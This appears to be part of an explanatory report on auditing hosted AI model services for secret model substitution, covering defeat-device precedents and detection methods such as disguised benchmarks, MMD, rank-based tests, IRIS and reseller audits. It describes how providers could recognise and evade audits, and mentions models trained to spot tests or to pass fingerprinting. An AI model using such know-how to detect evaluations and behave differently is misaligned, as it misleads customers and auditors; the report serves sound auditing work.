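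These phones and drivers recognised benchmarks by the program's name, much as a provider might recognise a question by its exact text, so changing the name was enough to defeat them. Because the testers had the phone in front of them, they could also watch its processor speed while the benchmark ran and see how the score was being raised. Someone testing a hosted model sees only the answers, and perhaps response times and log probabilities, which the provider can alter. If a disguised benchmark gets a high score, the tester can't tell whether the provider is honest or has recognised the benchmark despite the disguise.

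### Volkswagen's emissions software

The most serious precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants. A related device in cars with larger engines allowed up to nine times the permitted amount.

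The official test followed a fixed, public procedure, so it was easy to recognise. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car that follows the test's exact speeds while nobody turns the wheel is almost certainly in a laboratory.

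Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions from Volkswagen cars on the road instead of in the laboratory. One car exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The EPA and California's regulator then demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

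Volkswagen first admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million cars, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a report for the US Congress (Yacobucci, 2015). The EPA settlements eventually covered about 590,000. The affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, so the software had been passing official tests for about six years. Researchers have been auditing the providers of hosted models for a much shorter time, so the lack of a documented case so far is only weak evidence that providers don't game tests.

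Even so, Volkswagen's cars were easier to investigate than a hosted model in several ways:

- **The researchers had the car.** They knew that the car they drove on the road was the same one that would pass in the laboratory. Other researchers later extracted the engine software and found the code that recognised the test. A tester can't extract anything from a provider's servers, and the provider can change its routing rule at any time or apply it only to certain accounts.
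- **The result was easy to measure.** A car's emissions can be compared with a legal limit on any road. Most ordinary prompts to an AI model have no answer key, so it is harder to show that a service performs worse outside the test.
- **The difference was enormous.** Emissions at 15 times the limit can't be a measurement error. A substitute model may be only a few points worse than the claimed one, and honest services can differ by that much.
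- **The regulator had leverage.** The EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. A customer of an AI provider can threaten to leave, but can't stop the provider from selling to everyone else.

These precedents show that companies will build software to recognise a test when it is public, predictable and important for sales, and that several competitors may do it at once. They don't show how common the practice is among AI providers. Nobody knows how many manufacturers built such software without being caught, or how many could have but didn't.

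### Rules against recognising a test

Some benchmark organisers ban the practice. MLPerf, a group of benchmarks that measure how fast AI hardware and software run, forbids entrants from building systems that detect a benchmark and behave differently, or that contain information about the test data. MLPerf can reject results that break these rules. The rules apply only to companies that submit results, so they don't cover a provider that sells access to a model but never enters MLPerf.

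There seems to be no law that specifically bans AI providers from recognising tests, but more general laws can apply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Commission used it against Volkswagen in 2016 for advertising its diesel cars as clean. A provider that advertises and bills for one model while secretly running another is making a false claim about its product, whether or not it also recognises tests. It may also be breaking its contract, depending on how much freedom the terms give it to change models. Buyers of Samsung's Galaxy S4 sued the company because the phone sped up for benchmarks, and Samsung agreed to settle in 2019.

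Customers of shadow APIs would find these laws hard to use, because most of the operators are anonymous and four of the 17 services had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues published. Customers may also have reasons not to complain, since the developers' terms forbid reselling access and OpenAI warns that it may suspend the accounts of people who use its API from unsupported countries.

The law on car emissions is much more specific. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) bans devices like Volkswagen's. It also allows the EPA to test cars for them under any conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter. Both provisions were already in force while the official tests were missing Volkswagen's software. On September 25, 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told manufacturers that they could expect such tests in addition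 to the standard ones.

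## Can a tester disguise the questions?

A tester can easily stop a provider from finding the questions on a published list, but it is much harder to make the questions not look like an exam. Phone software recognised benchmark apps by name, so renaming the app was enough to expose the practice. An AI provider can also recognise a test by the meaning of a question, its layout and the pattern of requests around it, and each kind of disguise hides only some of these signs.

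### Unpublished questions

If a tester writes new questions and keeps them private, the provider has no copy to match them against. The set can be small, since about 134 MMLU questions are enough to distinguish Llama-3-70B from Llama-3-8B. But an exam-like format can still reveal that the questions are a test, as it seems to have done with OpenAI's private tests.

New questions have no reported score, so the tester needs a reference run. The questions also need correct answers, which even experts find hard to supply. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which found that more than 92% of the problems were valid but only 59.6% of the answers were. Wrong answers do limited harm in this test because the tester marks both services with the same answer key. If a fifth of the answers were wrong, the 15.4-point gap between the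 two Llama models would shrink to about 12.3 points, and the tester would need about 250 questions instead of 134.

The questions stop being secret once the tester sends them. A provider that keeps its customers' prompts, and later works out which account was testing it, can add those questions to its list. Sending each question only once is safest, but then the tester can't use repeated attempts to reduce the noise in a small test.

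Testers can avoid writing new questions by using a benchmark that gets them regularly, such as the AIME, which has new problems every year. Once the problems are public, though, a provider can add them to its list within hours, and their layout stays the same each year. There are also only 30 of them, so with one attempt at each, a tester comparing two separate runs can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 35 percentage points or more.

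### Reworded questions

Rewording a public question prevents a provider from recognising it by searching for its exact text, and the tester can keep the old answer key. Rewording also costs little when a language model does it. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write about 265,000 new versions of some 53,000 questions from six benchmarks for *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025).

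A provider that searches by meaning may still match a reworded question to the original. Lunardi and colleagues left the answer options unchanged, so a provider could match those alone. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allowed a rewording to share almost 80% of its words with the original, as long as it kept the meaning. In an example from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), a problem about books on a shelf moves to an artist's studio, but the first book is still 31 mm thick and the second 50 mm. These experiments measured how rewording affects scores, but not how easily a provider could recognise the new versions.

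### Does rewording make a question harder?

Most models score a little lower on reworded questions. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks, with each model set to always choose the most likely token. The table shows three of them. The first figure in each cell is the score on the original questions, and the second is the average over the originals and their rewordings.

| Model | TruthfulQA (facts) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) |
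|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 / 73.7 | 94.0 / 89.7 | 94.4 / 90.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4 / 49.9 | 93.2 / 87.0 | 81.1 / 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 / 28.8 | 84.9 / 80.0 | 49.2 / 52.4 |

All 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on reworded GSM8K questions. The other benchmarks gave mixed results, though the MATH-500 figures come from only 152 questions. Results on individual questions changed more than the average scores did. For some models, on more than a fifth of the questions, the result with the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. A tester should therefore send the same rewordings to both services.

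Lunardi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested 34 models. On MMLU, 28 of them did worse on reworded questions, five did about the same and one did better. The ranking of the models barely changed, so reworded questions can still separate strong models from weak ones. Slightly fewer models did worse on the newer benchmarks, as one would expect if models had memorised the older ones. But this trend wasn't statistically significant, and the newest of the six benchmarks dates from 2020.

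The effect of rewording on scores varies between experiments. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 points for two small models on science questions. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, rewording 275 problems produced no statistically significant change for any model. However, that test could reliably detect only changes of at least 5.2 points for one model and 7.9 points for another.

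Some kinds of rewording cause many more errors than others. Thakur and colleagues tried 32 kinds on eight models. Adding blank space turned 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% wrong. The kinds that caused the most errors were largely the same across models. Retelling a problem from the viewpoint of a chef or a farmer caused more errors than replacing the names in it. This is a problem for testers, because a new setting probably hides a question better than new names do.

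In the same experiments, the model Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions but answered every version correctly for only 38.2% of them. The lower figure is compatible with a modest fall in the average score. Each problem had about 20 new versions on average across the three benchmarks, and a model with an independent 5% chance of failing each version would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

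### Newly generated variants

A tester can also change the numbers, conditions or setting of a public question so that a stored answer to the original is wrong. But if the tester uses a program to generate problems from templates, as *EngTrace* does, all the problems from one template share their wording, so a provider that has seen a few can recognise the rest.

The rewritten questions also need correct answers. Zhou and colleagues checked three earlier rewriting methods and found wrong answers in 5% to 13% of the GSM8K versions and 13% to 20% of the MATH versions. Their own method accepts a rewritten question only if its answer is proved. One language model rewrites the problem, another translates it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a third looks for a proof, which Lean then checks. A language model also has to judge that the translation matches the original wording,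 which Lean can't guarantee. People audited 2,400 questions from all four methods and agreed with every automatic verdict.

This care limits the number of questions available. The method produced a variant for 88% of the GSM8K problems and 59% of the MATH problems, and it succeeded less often on harder problems. It worked so rarely on AIME problems that Zhou and colleagues left them out.

Variants can also be harder or easier than the originals. One small model, Qwen2-1.5B, scored 21.1 points lower on variants of the easiest MATH problems. Some other models improved, often because the variants stated the conditions more clearly or relied less on a diagram.

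### Spreading the test out

A tester can hide the sudden run of hard questions by spreading them over time and across several accounts. With 1,000 questions, 30 days and five accounts, each account sends about seven a day, which a provider could easily overlook among a few hundred ordinary requests. But a provider that checks every prompt against a list of public benchmark questions will still catch them, however rarely they arrive.

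The tester has to pay for several accounts and needs enough real traffic to hide the questions in. The tester should also send each question to the reference on the same day, in case of an update. In return, the test covers busy and quiet hours over a whole month. Zhang and colleagues warn that a service that passes during one period may not stay consistent afterwards.

*One Token Is Enough* uses everyday requests, such as asking for a random colour, and proposes that the tester reword them for each test and mix them with ordinary traffic. A check takes about 240 requests with one-word answers, so the tester has little traffic to disguise. The paper does not test whether the method still identifies models reliably when the wording changes, leaving that to future work.

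### Comparing public and disguised questions

A tester can check directly whether the suspect service recognises benchmark questions by sending both public and disguised questions to it and to a reference service. The tester can, for example, split a benchmark at random, leave half of the questions as published and reword the rest, so that neither service receives two versions of the same question.

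The scores below are hypothetical, with 1,000 questions behind each one.

| | Public questions | Disguised questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 78 | 74 | 4 |
| Suspect service | 77 | 62 | 15 |

The suspect service's score falls by 11 points more than the reference's:

excess gap = (77 − 62) − (78 − 74) = 11.

All four scores have random error, and their variances add up:

standard error = √([0.78 × 0.22 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.77 × 0.23 + 0.62 × 0.38]/1,000) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

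The excess gap is nearly four standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from about 5.5 to 16.5 points. If the true excess gap were zero, chance would produce one this large less than once in 10,000 tests. This calculation treats the four runs as independent. Comparing the two services question by question would usually reduce the standard error.

Without the reference, the tester would see a fall of 15 points and couldn't tell how much of it the provider caused. The rewording may have made the questions harder. The claimed model may also have trained on the public questions, which raises its score on them and makes the disguised ones look harder. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) found high levels of such contamination in several popular models, including Llama-3-70B. The reference is a genuine copy of the claimed model, so it has had the same training. It also gets the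 same reworded questions, so its 4-point fall includes both effects.

Dekoninck and colleagues faced a similar problem when measuring contamination. They compared each model's score on a benchmark with its score on reworded or newly generated questions. The two sets were rarely equally hard, so they used the scores of 20 other models to predict how well an uncontaminated model would do. Someone testing a hosted open-weight model can avoid this step by running a genuine copy of the model.

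The combination of scores also helps to show what is wrong. If the reference scores 78 and 74, as above, the suspect service's results might mean the following:

| Public | Disguised | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 73 | The service is honest, or the provider recognises both sets |
| 66 | 62 | A weaker model or faulty software answers everything |
| 77 | 62 | The provider recognises the public set, or a substitute has trained on it |

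A tester who only wants to know whether the service performs worse than the reference can skip the public questions. In the example, the suspect service scores 12 points below the reference on the disguised set, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The public questions show whether the service would have passed an ordinary benchmark test.

The tester can check whether a substitute's training explains the scores in the last row by running some likely substitutes on both sets and seeing whether any reproduces the pattern. Small excess gaps need particular care because rewording lowers some models' scores more than others. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues measured losses that differed by up to 3.1 points between models.

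The disguise doesn't have to work every time. If the substitute is equally far behind the claimed model on both sets,

excess gap = (share of public questions recognised − share of disguised questions recognised) × gap between the models.

With 1,000 questions per score, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an excess gap of about 7.8 points. If the substitute is 15.4 points worse than the claimed model, the disguise would have to lower the share of questions the provider recognises by about 51 percentage points, for example from 95% to 44%, to produce a gap that large.

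If the public and disguised questions come from the same account, a provider that recognises one public question may treat the disguised ones as a test too, and the excess gap would then disappear. The tester should use separate accounts on the same price plan, or send the disguised questions first.

### Mixing kinds of challenge

A provider may recognise one kind of test but miss another. *Trust from afar*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an experiment with altered versions of GPT-2. One responder switched models to pass the test. It passed challenges based on repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. Overall, the choice of challenges affected detection more than the type of alteration did.

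This is a good reason to combine multiple-choice questions, long problems, programming tasks and casual requests in one test. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny compared with the models that providers sell now. A provider could also learn to recognise several kinds of challenge. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test by itself can rule out switching during an audit.

### Using real requests

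A tester can reword exam questions and spread them out, but a provider doesn't need to recognise a particular question if it can tell that few ordinary customers would ask it. To help models spot tests, Li and colleagues asked them, among other things, whether an exchange seemed natural, with spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone and reactions to earlier answers. A reworded physics question usually has none of these. Choosing such prompts for each model, instead of using a fixed set, raised its AUROC for spotting tests by up to 0.08, so a provider could probably improve its detector by tuning it.

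The safest way to disguise a test is to use requests that customers really made. The tester can take a random sample of requests that the service has already answered, then send the same prompts to the reference. The provider can't recognise these requests as a test, because the tester picks them only after the service has answered them. The result also applies directly to the customer's own use.

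Most real requests have no answer key, so the answers are hard to score. Some can be checked directly. For example, a tester can run code against the customer's tests, or compare figures extracted from an invoice with the invoice itself. For other requests, people or another model can judge the two services' answers without knowing which service wrote each, but their judgments add noise. A tester who scores only the tasks that are easy to check could miss a provider that sends the others to a substitute.

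Real requests are also often so easy that both models do almost equally well on them. If the claimed model succeeded on 95% of them and the substitute on 92%, the tester would need about 1,050 requests to tell the two apart. For a long conversation, the tester also has to send the reference copy all the earlier messages. Unless the tester runs that copy, a second company sees the customer's documents.

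Zhu and colleagues also use prompts meant to look like ordinary traffic, but their test compares the answers statistically and needs no answer key.

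## Do tests that compare wording instead of scores avoid the problem?

Tests that compare wording only partly avoid the problem. They need no answer key, so the tester can send any prompt, including ones that look like everyday use. But most of these tests rely on a short list of unusual prompts or send the same prompt many times, and a provider can recognise either pattern. The hardest test to recognise sends about a hundred everyday prompts, once each. It can detect some 4-bit copies of a model but misses most 8-bit ones.

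### Asking the model what it is

The simplest test is to ask the service which model it is. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who developed you?" to four open-weight models and their 8-bit copies, 500 times each. The models named only their family and developer. When asked about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time and often refused or made something up, so a tester can't use these questions to distinguish Llama-3-70B from Llama-3-8B.

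A provider can also use the system prompt to tell a substitute model that it is the advertised one. Cai and colleagues told three other models that they were LLaMA, from Meta, and the models usually identified themselves that way, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction. The provider doesn't need to recognise the test question, because the system prompt applies to every request.

LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese published in 2025, sends eight fixed queries instead. Its software turns the answers into a list of numbers and looks for the known model whose list is closest. Eight requests cost very little, but a provider can recognise the test by checking for only eight prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that researchers have also fine-tuned weaker models to pass fingerprinting tests.

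LLMmap can also wrongly flag an honest service. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran it on 16 services that were serving the claimed model, and it misidentified the model in five. But they were comparing it with their own method, and fingerprinting produced only 3% false alarms in the shadow API audit. The results evidently depend on how the tester sets up the test.

Software can also learn a model's style from its answers to ordinary prompts, which are harder for a provider to recognise as a test. In earlier research, such classifiers were about 98% accurate at identifying which of several models had written a text, and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in the same family. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. These classifiers were only about 50% accurate at telling the originals from their 8-bit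 copies, which is no better than guessing.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a more general method, model equality testing, in 2024. The tester sends the same prompts several times each to the service and to a genuine copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Cai and colleagues had the models continue 25 Wikipedia passages in several languages for up to 50 tokens each.

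The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Cai and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match in three positions. The test then combines three averages into a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity between two service answers) + (average similarity between two reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a service answer and a reference answer).

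If the same model wrote all the answers, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but a service answer and a reference answer match in only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

To find out whether 6 is large, the tester uses a permutation test. They mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two new groups and calculate MMD² again. Cai and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times. The results show how large MMD² gets by chance, so the tester reports a difference if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value as large as the original.

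Zhu and colleagues note that Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test flagged some public services whose answers differed from those of the published model. Cai and colleagues then tried the test against mixed routing, using 8-bit copies as substitutes. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy of a large Llama model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is also how often it flags honest services. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when the copy wrote every answer. An 8-bit copy is about the hardest substitute to detect, so a provider that sent a fifth of requests to a different model would be easier to catch.

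The test can also flag a genuine model because of the software around it. Zhu and colleagues used a version that compares answers character by character, and it flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every other character by one position. Once Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials. Cai and colleagues point out that the outputs of two services running the same model can differ quite a lot, even when one is a reputable host such as Together.ai.

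Tests that compare wording can use any prompts, so a provider can't detect them simply by keeping a list of known prompts. But these tests need repeated answers, usually about ten per prompt, and a provider can recognise the test from the repetition.

### One answer to each ordinary prompt

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test so that the service never sees the same prompt twice. It works as follows:

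1. The tester sends the service 100 prompts, once each. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. A genuine copy of the model, on the tester's own computer, answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The genuine copy scores every answer, including the service's. At each position it ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its tokens, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0 and a more surprising one scores higher.
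4. For each prompt, the tester works out where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers.

The position for prompt i is

r_i = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score)/100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. Over many prompts, the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute may choose words that the genuine model finds surprising, and its positions then bunch up near 1.

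The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the spread is. The tester sorts the n positions from lowest to highest, writes r_(i) for the i-th of them, and calculates

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]².

With four prompts, evenly spaced positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Positions of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. With 100 prompts, a genuine model produces an ω² above about 0.46 less than 5% of the time.

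Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power by varying the share of answers from a quantized copy between 0% and 100% and averaging the power over that range. A test that flagged services at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The researchers gave MMD the same number of service answers, ten for each of ten prompts.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
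| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank-based test did no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, but it was more useful against 4-bit copies. The test's power, or its chance of detecting a substitution, normally rises with the share of answers the copy writes, so it must have been at least 64% when the 4-bit Llama wrote all the answers. That took 100 short answers, whereas detecting a 4-bit copy of a somewhat larger Llama by its GSM8K score would take well over a thousand questions.

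The choice of prompts matters too. With programming tasks instead of conversations, the rank-based test's result for the 4-bit Gemma fell to 0.136, slightly below MMD's 0.170. Both tests did much better when the provider had added a hidden system prompt meant to remove the model's safeguards. The rank-based test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 in all six of those experiments.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the test many times on each of the live services they examined, counting a difference as significant if the test flagged it in more than half of the trials. The test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at the host Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged Gemma-2-9B at Nebius in 31% and Mistral-7B at Hugging Face in 19%. When Zhu and colleagues ran the genuine models themselves on a different GPU, the test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials. Nebius and Novita were therefore serving Llama differently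 in some way, but the test can't show whether the cause was quantization, an unusual inference engine or a changed setting.

This test gives a provider less to recognise than the others do, though two features of the experiments could reveal it. WildChat is public, so a provider could add its prompts to a list of known test questions, as it could with a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues limited each answer to 30 tokens, and a hundred requests with that limit from one account would look odd. A tester can avoid both problems by using private prompts, asking for full-length answers and keeping only the first 30 tokens.

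The rank-based test needs only one answer to each request, so it also works with requests that the service has already answered. This is the safest way to disguise the test. Any past request will do if the customer kept the full prompt and knows the settings. The customer also needs to run a genuine copy of the model, which limits the method to open-weight models.

Zhu and colleagues say they haven't tried their test against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider might predict which prompts will produce unusual scores and send those to the claimed model. It would have to make that prediction for every customer's prompts, and it would save less money as it sent more of them to the claimed model.

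### Asking for random strings

When asked for random digits, each language model favours some digits and patterns over others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, a test that uses these biases to identify a model and to estimate how much traffic a provider sends to a substitute. IRIS needs only the text of the answers.

The tester first asks the claimed model and several likely substitutes to produce random strings, such as 16 coin flips or eight digits. A classifier learns to distinguish the models by features such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs are. The tester then sets a threshold for how untypical of the genuine model an answer must be to count as a "tell", so that only a small share of that model's own answers qualify. If the service produces more tells than the genuine model does, another model is probably writing some of the service's answers.

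The number of tells also gives an estimate of the share of substituted traffic:

share = (f − a)/(q − a),

where f is the rate of tells from the service, a the rate from the genuine model and q the rate from the substitute. If the genuine model produces tells in 5% of its answers, the substitute in 65% and the service in 23%, the estimated share is (23 − 5)/(65 − 5), or 30%. If the tester doesn't know what the substitute is, they can set q to 100%, which gives a lower limit on the share.

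The researchers collected answers from 17 models through OpenRouter and mixed them to imitate a dishonest gateway, which gave 272 combinations of claimed model and substitute. In 218 of these, the substitute's rate of tells was at least 15 points above the genuine model's. For those pairs, a test using 80 requests detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85, which fell to 0.67 at 20% substitution and 0.30 at 10%. The estimated share of substituted answers was usually within about four points of the true share. When the classifier had not been trained on the substitute, the power at 30% substitution was still 0.78.

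The other 54 combinations were too hard for the test. Some paired closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models, and in others the claimed model's output was not very distinctive. The closely related pairs matter because a cheaper model from the same family is one of the most likely substitutes.

On average, IRIS wrongly flagged a genuine service in 1.7% of trials, but the rate was much higher for some pairs, reaching 56% for one. A stricter version of the test reduced the average to 0.65% and the worst case to 39%, but also lowered the power at 30% substitution from 0.85 to 0.78.

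IRIS can detect quantization that barely shows in a benchmark score. In one experiment, every string of coin flips from a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B revealed the quantization, compared with 35% of those from a 4-bit copy of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. IRIS also detects honest differences between hosts. When it compared hosts offering the same open-weight model, it could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. In one pair, both hosts advertised 8-bit precision, yet the test separated their answers perfectly.

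A request for 16 random bits is easy to recognise, so the researchers tested several disguises. One presented the bits as assignments to group A or B, and another as a code for a communications protocol. A simple filter based on the words in the prompt caught all 13 plain requests and three of the four disguised ones. With the disguises, eight answers were still enough to identify the right model among six at least 99% of the time. But each wording somewhat changes the patterns in a model's answers, so the tester has to collect new reference answers for every disguise.

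A provider could also flag answers that consist only of zeros and ones. This kind of filter caught 78% to 100% of the answers to plain requests and simple disguises. It caught none when the prompt asked the model to put the bits inside a line from a device log, and eight answers were still enough to identify the right model among five every time. Because the filter works only after a model has answered, the provider would have to discard each flagged answer and ask the claimed model for another.

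These experiments used fixed filters, which a tester can keep evading with new disguises. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* identifies the "key open threat" as a provider that understands what a prompt is asking for, whatever the wording. A small language model reading each prompt might well do this. The researchers suggest asking the service to begin its answer to a real task with a few random digits, which would make the test harder to separate from ordinary work, but they give no results for this.

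### Two tests built for resellers

Fang et al. and Miao et al. each designed a test that compares a reseller with a trusted API. The two tests have nearly opposite strengths.

Fang and colleagues ask for obscure numerical facts at the edge of the claimed model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most good models agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change between attempts. On some facts between these extremes, a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one.

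The claimed model generates the facts, and the tester keeps those it answers consistently when asked again. The tester usually also drops any that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The tester then asks the claimed model all the questions once more to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different answers to about 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Because 3 is a small number, the test allows for a true rate of up to about 4.4%, the upper 99% confidence bound, and would flag a reseller with 16 or more mismatches out of 224.

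Fang and colleagues tried 155 substitutions among 16 models, excluding those where the substitute was in a more expensive class, and this test caught them all. It raised no false alarms in 44 trials with genuine models, though the true rate could be as high as 6.6%. An audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra.

Fang and colleagues then compared their test with others on five models, under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. They kept the reference settings the same, so the comparison tested each method against changes that an honest reseller might make.

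| Method | False alarms on the genuine model | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Model equality testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

Model equality testing caught every substitution only because it flagged almost everything. The comparison puts this method at a disadvantage, because the method assumes that both services use the same settings. In simpler trials without differences in settings, it flagged one genuine model out of 16.

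A test that allows harmless changes also misses some that a customer might care about. Fang and colleagues' test flagged none of nine services running 4-bit or 8-bit copies, so a reseller could save money by quantizing the model and still pass. Comparing answers question by question, as is done with benchmark results, distinguished three of five hosts of GLM-4.7 from the reference.

Mixed routing also makes the test less powerful. Fang and colleagues simulated this routing with stored answers, asking every question twice. To catch the reseller 95% of the time, the test needed 15% to 34% of requests to go to a budget substitute, or 22% to 55% to go to a substitute closer in quality to the claimed model.

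On 11 real platforms, the test flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, where at most about two false alarms would be expected. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey. One platform's Opus differed from the reference on 47.9% of the questions, compared with 4.3% for the genuine model. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. Customers who paid less often seem to have been getting something other than the genuine model, though Fang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

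A provider can't keep a list of these questions, because the tester can generate new ones for each audit. But it could still recognise them in their original form, because they arrive in batches of ten, all of one type, with blanks to fill in. Fang and colleagues rewrote them as ordinary questions and sent them one at a time, and the test still caught all ten substitutions they tried, with no false alarms in five trials. Even so, few customers ask for hundreds of boiling points and chromosome counts, so a reseller could send every question about an obscure number to the claimed model and lose very little money. Fang and colleagues accept that their test isn't secure against a provider that recognises its questions perfectly.

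Miao and colleagues use only five prompts that each ask the model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester sends each prompt 50 times and compares how often the model picks each option with how often it appears in 1,000 stored answers from the trusted API. A chi-squared test, a standard way to compare two sets of counts, gives each prompt a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if both services run the same model.

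The five p-values may be related, and perhaps only one prompt separates the two models. Miao and colleagues therefore combine them with a method in which one very small value can decide the result:

T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)] over the prompts, and combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four each give 0.5, those four add nothing to T, which is about 64. The combined p-value is then 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

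The test clearly distinguished the claimed model from its substitute in all 240 pairings of 16 models. For the four models examined most closely, it gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048. The experiments used official APIs and the researchers' own servers instead of resellers, and they simulated the mixed routing.

Tests that compare wording can wrongly flag small changes in settings as a substitution. Miao and colleagues kept the claimed model and tried 26 changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, altering the temperature or asking for answers in lower case. Under minor changes, the test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 31% of the time but often flagged the GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models. Under moderate changes, it flagged DeepSeek's model at least 99% of the time. A customer may want to know if a reseller has secretly added a prompt,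 but the test could also flag a reseller that added one openly as having switched models.

Miao and colleagues' test is also much easier to recognise, because its five prompts are published and it sends each of them 50 times. The way it combines the p-values helps if a reseller overlooks one of the prompts, but a reseller can easily list all five. Miao and colleagues leave the problem of resellers recognising the test to future work.

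Which test to use therefore depends on what the tester suspects. Fang and colleagues' questions are better for checking whether a reseller has swapped in another model, because an added prompt or a different host seldom changes the result. Miao and colleagues' test is more sensitive to changes in how a reseller runs a model and is cheap enough to run daily, but it is worth relying on only if the reseller isn't looking for it.

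### Comparing log probabilities

When a service returns log probabilities, the tester can compare those instead of the text. The tester sends the same prompt to the service and to a genuine copy of the model, with both set to always choose the most likely token, and compares the log probability of each token until the two answers differ. If the genuine copy gives a token a probability of 0.90 and the service gives it 0.85, the log probabilities are −0.105 and −0.163. Comparing the text would miss this difference because both answers contain the same token.

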